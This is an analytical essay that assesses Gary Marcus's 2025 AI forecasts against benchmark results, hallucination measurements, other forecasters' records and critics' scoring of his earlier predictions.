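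To support his claim, Marcus named two prominent researchers who had voiced doubts in 2025, Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He thought current models generalised far worse than people do. A few days later, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. Sutskever's comments support Marcus's view that scaling is not enough for AGI, but count against the idea that it has stopped bringing improvements.

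Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, was more dismissive. He argued in September that LLMs are a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. But his proposed alternative is very different from Marcus's. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, as the neurosymbolic AI that Marcus favors often does.

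Benchmark scores meanwhile kept rising. Epoch AI compared results at the end of 2025 with forecasts that 421 people had made in a survey around the start of the year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about the pace of progress.

| Benchmark | What it tests | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
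|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

Except in software engineering, progress matched or beat what even this group expected. The scores don't show which method of scaling produced the gains. Most of the benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such problems. Marcus deserves credit for anticipating this pattern in his forecasts about o3 and similar models.

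Diminishing returns can also coexist with rapid progress. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, returns are diminishing, but a company that keeps multiplying its computing power will still make steady gains. The serious worry is that companies won't be able to keep multiplying it. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* says time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will already take up a sizeable part of spending on computing power.

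No such slowdown had shown up by October 2026, when Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In March 2025, he had written that pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at answer time and the software around agents would all keep driving progress through 2028, and he found that so far they had. Most forecasters had expected less progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting, did worst along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated progress, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. He has an interest in this conclusion because critics had accused him of believing the industry's hype, but many of the results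 he uses are public. He also notes that, as he and most other forecasters had expected, AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

Progress may even have accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, Marcus's statement looks wrong if it covers all the ways companies were scaling. It is more defensible as a claim about pretraining alone, and whether he is right that scaling won't lead to AGI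 remains open.

### Hallucinations and reasoning errors

Marcus predicted with high confidence that hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would "continue to haunt" generative AI. He was plainly right about hallucinations in 2025. OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, its test of facts about public figures. That was about twice the rate of the older o1. GPT-5 did much better than o3. When OpenAI tested the models with web search on prompts typical of ChatGPT's users, it found major factual errors in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses when GPT-5 reasoned first, compared with 22% of o3's.

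Even a fall of more than three-quarters in the error rate doesn't make the forecast false. At 4.8%, someone who asks twenty questions a day gets about one answer with a major error daily. At 0.1%, a service that answers a billion questions a day would still give a million bad answers. Almost any rate above zero could "haunt" generative AI in this sense. Marcus could have made a much more informative forecast by naming a test and a number, for example that no model would get below 10% on PersonQA.

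Models can also hallucinate less by declining to answer when they are uncertain. In September 2025, OpenAI gave an example from a test of short factual questions. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined only 1%. It gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the GPT-5 model, with about the same number of correct ones.

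The testing firm Artificial Analysis tries to measure this difference with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. By that formula, the small GPT-5 model would score 33% (26 out of 78) and o4-mini 99% (75 out of 76). The rate measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, so a model with a high rate may still give few false answers if it knows a lot.

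Leading models still differed widely on this measure in late 2026. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's results suggest that developers can train models to guess far less often, though none of these models had a rate of zero.

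The forecast about reasoning is true for much the same reason, even though 2025 was a remarkable year for AI reasoning. OpenAI's experimental model and a model from Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level on the problems from July's International Mathematical Olympiad, solving the first five but not the sixth. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

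A month earlier, Apple researchers had reported much poorer results on puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The models did well with a few discs but failed completely with more, even when given the algorithm. Critics objected that writing out every move could exceed the models' output limits, and that some of the study's other puzzles had no solution. These objections weaken the study as evidence, but it wasn't needed to show that models still made silly mistakes, because users ran into them all the time. An olympiad medal doesn't contradict Marcus's forecast, because it shows how well a model can reason at its best, and he predicted only that models would sometimes reason badly.

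His broader doubts about AI reasoning fared worse in 2026. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict progress like this, in July 2025, and Todd notes that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

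## How have others judged his forecasts and his scoring?

Nobody appears to have published grades for all seventeen of Marcus's high-confidence forecasts. A few people have commented generally on his record for 2025, and one reviewer graded a single forecast from the January list. The most detailed criticism covers other claims, namely his forecasts for 2024 and everything he wrote in his newsletter between 2022 and early 2026.

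### Verdicts on 2025

The only independent grade comes from Taylor, who reviewed a sample of AI predictions on the forum LessWrong around the end of 2025. Of the sample's twelve predictions about 2025, Marcus's forecast that no system would solve more than four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks was the only one Taylor marked simply "Correct".

Most of the others had expected too much. One person had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Another had expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. Brundage also did badly. He had written that AI capable of causing a very serious incident seemed likely to arrive that year, and Taylor judged this "likely false".

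Marcus compares well with the other forecasters, but Taylor called the predictions a convenience sample and preferred specific ones, which probably helped Marcus's numerical forecast. Taylor also warned of a selection effect, since people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive soon. A sceptic will do better than such a group in any year when AI falls short of their expectations.

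The podcast host Andrew Keen was more enthusiastic. In the notes to an episode of Keen On America, he called Marcus's warnings "eerily accurate" and suggested that Marcus could have scripted 2025 a year in advance. Keen mentioned the limits of LLMs, OpenAI's finances and the hype about AGI, but he didn't go through individual forecasts.

The readers who replied to Marcus's December post didn't either. They mostly discussed hallucinations, the AI bubble and whether AGI is worth pursuing. One complained of "another 'I was right post'" and asked for something new.

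Benjamin Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, from February 2025, is about Marcus's lists of problems that AI gets wrong, starting with one he wrote about GPT-2 in 2020. Todd objected that Marcus was now citing failures that the best models had already overcome. If Todd was right, Marcus was out of date about what AI could do at the time, but that doesn't bear directly on his forecasts for the end of the year.

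### The dispute over 2024

Marcus counted all seven of his main forecasts for 2024 as right. In 2025, before GPT-5 came out, he asked Oliver Habryka for a critique of them, and Habryka gave him 3.25 out of 7.

Habryka inverted each forecast and asked whether the original or the inversion fitted the year better. Marcus had predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, for example, so the inversion was fewer than seven or more than ten. This test is useful for short, loose forecasts because the grader has to say what would have counted as a miss. Habryka then gave each forecast a score between 0 and 1.

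| Forecast for 2024 | Habryka's assessment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 GPT-4-level models | More than 20, from over ten companies | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | False, because of reasoning models such as o3 | 0 |
| Price wars | True enough | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | Unclear, leaning towards true | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Clearly true | 1 |
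| Modest lasting corporate adoption | "Extremely false" | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Mostly false, since Nvidia and others earned a great deal | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **3.25** |

He thought that 4 out of 7 would also be reasonable, and that 5 would be a serious stretch.

Marcus replied that the reading was "incredibly uncharitable" and showed signs of motivated reasoning. The zero for the second forecast annoyed him most. He wrote that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent, and that he had taken a risk by saying it wasn't. He also objected that Habryka had made up his own definition of profits, and that a company that tries a technology hasn't necessarily adopted it.

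One commenter was surprised to agree with Marcus on almost all of the forecasts. He pointed out that GPT-5 had not come out in 2024 and that many companies were still struggling to get anything useful out of AI. Another commenter looked up old prediction markets and found that in January 2024, the odds of GPT-5 coming out before 2025 were 76% in one of them, so Marcus had disagreed with the crowd about the release.

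But the release was only part of his forecast. His main claim was that there would be no massive advance, with GPT-5 added in brackets, and several commenters thought the main claim should count for more. Otherwise the result would depend on branding, since OpenAI could have made a correct forecast false just by calling one of its reasoning models GPT-5. Half credit seems fair.

Marcus has the better case on profits, because he was plainly talking about companies that sell models, not the companies that sell them chips. On adoption, Habryka's evidence was mainly that every corporation was trying to put AI into its products, which shows a lot of interest but not how much of the use would last. The criticism of Marcus's forecast for the number of models is mostly fair, because he gave an upper limit and the actual number exceeded it. He replied that people had been surprised when he said such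 models would become widespread, but one commenter remembered that people in his own circle had expected dozens by mid-2023.

Marcus would have 6.15 out of 7 with full credit for the forecasts on GPT-5, adoption and profits. So most of the gap between his score and Habryka's comes from how the two men interpret three short phrases in those forecasts.

Habryka's score can't be applied to the 2025 forecasts, partly because Marcus worded several of them more carefully. In the January list, he specified that chip makers would do well while profits from models stayed modest, and he defined a "GPT-5 level" model by community consensus rather than by name. Both changes make the forecasts easier to grade. He also set only upper limits where he gave numbers, which makes those forecasts easier to get right. "No more than four tasks" is wrong only if the number turns out higher, while the earlier "seven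 to ten models" could be wrong in either direction.

### Grading four years of claims

In March 2026, David Goldblatt tried to assess Marcus's whole newsletter and posted the results on GitHub, as davegoldblatt, under the title *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. Using two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, he extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts going back to May 2022 and concluded that Marcus was more often right than wrong where there was evidence to check.

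The results varied a lot by subject. The evidence supported 57% of the 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of the 63 claims about an AI bubble. Goldblatt presented these figures in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces. He thought Marcus's specific technical criticisms were sharp, and that the evidence was strongest against his claims that deep learning was hitting a wall. Marcus had made those claims more and more often even as evidence against them accumulated. Goldblatt called the overall accuracy figure "a distraction".

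Others in the discussion found bigger problems. One read the data and reported that many of the supported claims were vague, obvious or opinions. An example was "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", which is hard to dispute and doesn't measure Marcus's ability to forecast. A writer who makes enough claims like that will have a high accuracy rate whatever happens to the industry.

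Another commenter asked why the dataset marked particular claims as supported, including one that Tesla's product names might have contributed to deaths. Goldblatt said there was evidence for that claim but conceded that the dataset didn't contain it: "There's no per-claim evidence trail." Claude had recorded its verdicts without reasons or sources. ChatGPT's separate check relied on documents from AI companies, which are unlikely to include much about those companies' failings. Goldblatt accepted that the result was closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict, and that using language models to grade claims about language models was somewhat circular.

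Another weakness of the bubble figure is that an undated claim that AI companies will crash can't be false just because they hadn't crashed by March 2026. One commenter doubted that Marcus had ever said the crash would come by then. It would be fairer to mark undated claims as unresolved, though a forecaster who never gives a date shouldn't get credit for them either.

The dataset is therefore of little use for checking Marcus's score of sixteen out of seventeen, because it mixes forecasts with descriptions of the present and its themes span nearly four years. The difference between the two subjects is still suggestive, since it roughly matches what other critics describe. Several people in the discussion accepted Marcus's complaints about unreliable models but rejected the conclusions he draws from them about the industry.

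### Were the forecasts too easy?

A milder form of the triviality objection also applies to the January list. One reader rewrote many of Marcus's forecasts "for fun" as if an AI optimist had made them. The forecast on agents became a prediction that they would be a popular topic and could work reliably in certain uses. "Less than 10% of the work force" became "up to 5%", and possibly 10%. Another reader asked whether 0% wouldn't also fit.

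The rewriting isn't always fair, since "could" and "up to" remove some of what Marcus committed to. For example, he said that agents would be far from reliable, and an optimist who expected dependable agents in most jobs would have been wrong. But the exercise works for many entries, because someone excited about AI in January 2025 could still have agreed that copyright suits would continue, that chip makers would do well and that robots wouldn't match the one in *The Jetsons*.

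Without an agreed measure, the forecast on jobs could also be misgraded. A reader mentioned an article in which the staffing company Adecco said that 13% of workers had reported losing their jobs because of AI in 2024, but the reader distrusted the figure because the article gave no source. A grader who accepted figures like that would have to mark one of Marcus's safest forecasts wrong.

A score of sixteen out of seventeen is weak evidence of skill if the forecasts were safe. If, for illustration, each forecast had a 90% chance of coming true and all were independent, anyone who made them would have a 48% chance of getting at least sixteen right. The real forecasts weren't independent. Those on reliability, hallucinations, reasoning and agents would all tend to come true in a year without a major breakthrough, so they amount to fewer than four separate tests.

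The Brier score doesn't solve this problem by itself. The probabilities in this example are invented. If a forecaster gives 95% to all seventeen statements and sixteen come true, each hit adds 0.05² and the miss adds 0.95²:

(16 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) / 17 ≈ 0.055

A more cautious forecaster who says 90% each time gets almost the same result:

(16 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 17 ≈ 0.057

The bold forecaster is ahead by less than 0.002. A single real disagreement with other people would matter much more. Suppose most people give one of the seventeen statements a 40% chance, Marcus gives it 90%, and it comes true. That statement adds 0.36 to their total and only 0.01 to his. Averaged over seventeen forecasts, his advantage is about 0.02, more than ten times the bold forecaster's lead. Judging whether Marcus forecasts well therefore requires knowing what other people expected.

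Marcus's defence is that others expected something else. He presented the January list as a reply to Musk, and said in the December post that the mood on AGI had been very different only a few months earlier. In an essay for Fortune (2025), he recalled that when he said scaling couldn't last, "the field was absolutely furious at me". In another post from early 2025, he called the ridicule of his 2022 essay on deep learning "deeply misplaced", though he conceded that the essay hadn't anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work.

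Marcus was in a minority on scaling in 2022, but by his own account that had changed before 2025 began. He wrote in his January list that talk of diminishing returns had become common.

Crowd forecasts suggest that the January list was less contrarian than it looks beside Musk's prediction. Forecasters on Metaculus made Marcus the clear favourite to win his bet with Brundage, although they also gave a 96% chance that more than two of the achievements he had proposed would happen before 2030. Neither forecast was specifically about 2025, but people who doubted that AI would manage eight tasks by the end of 2027 were unlikely to expect a single system to manage five by the end of 2025.

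Epoch AI analysed a survey whose questions Marcus had recommended to his readers. The survey is a tougher comparison because its respondents were unusually optimistic about the pace of AI. Even so, half of them didn't expect machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI gives no figure for 2025 alone, but probably few of them expected such machines within twelve months.

Even on agents, these optimists didn't clearly disagree with Marcus. Their median forecast for OSWorld was 60%, and an agent that fails two in five simple computer tasks is "far from reliable" by almost any standard. They could expect very fast progress and still agree with him that agents would be unreliable in December.

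His forecasts did contradict what some well-known people were telling the public, and being right about that has some value, since most investors and company managers heard more from Musk and Altman than from Metaculus. But Musk's and Altman's predictions were much easier to beat than those of people who forecast AI carefully.

### Forecasts with numbers

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, took the same survey on 13 December 2024 and reviewed her answers a year later. She forecast scores on five benchmarks, OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were, the revenue of the leading AI companies, and how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. She came third out of 421 respondents, according to Epoch AI.

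Cotra nevertheless reported several clear mistakes. She had been somewhat too optimistic about almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced o3's much higher score roughly a week after she answered. She wrote that she had "completely bombed" the question on revenue, having predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach about $17 billion a year when the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. Part of the error probably came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of about $4.5 billion when the true one may have been $6.4 billion. But applying her expected growth rate to the higher figure still gives only about $24 billion.

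Marcus's forecast that the same companies' profits would stay "modest or nonexistent" was still correct despite this growth. Their revenue rose almost fivefold in a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, but they spent even more. He was right about something important, but he didn't warn his readers that demand was growing much faster than even optimists expected, which was also important.

The survey also shows that well-informed people can score badly on hard questions. Three of its questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings, and all three ratings went up. The median respondent had put the chances at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. Those forecasts give a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone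 by, and the score doesn't show that these respondents knew less about AI than someone who correctly made an easier prediction, such as more copyright lawsuits.

The easiest things to measure aren't always the most important, and Epoch AI itself questions how well benchmark scores reflect AI's effects on society. Marcus asked whether people could rely on AI and whether it would replace workers, which arguably matters more than a score on OSWorld. He could have been more precise, for instance by naming a survey of employers.

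For 2026, Cotra also attached probabilities to some broader forecasts. She listed five tasks that AI probably couldn't yet do, such as organising a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each by the end of the year. She therefore expected to be wrong about one of the five. She also listed five harder tasks that she thought AI would still fail at, including organising a wedding for a hundred guests, and expected to be wrong about roughly one of those too.
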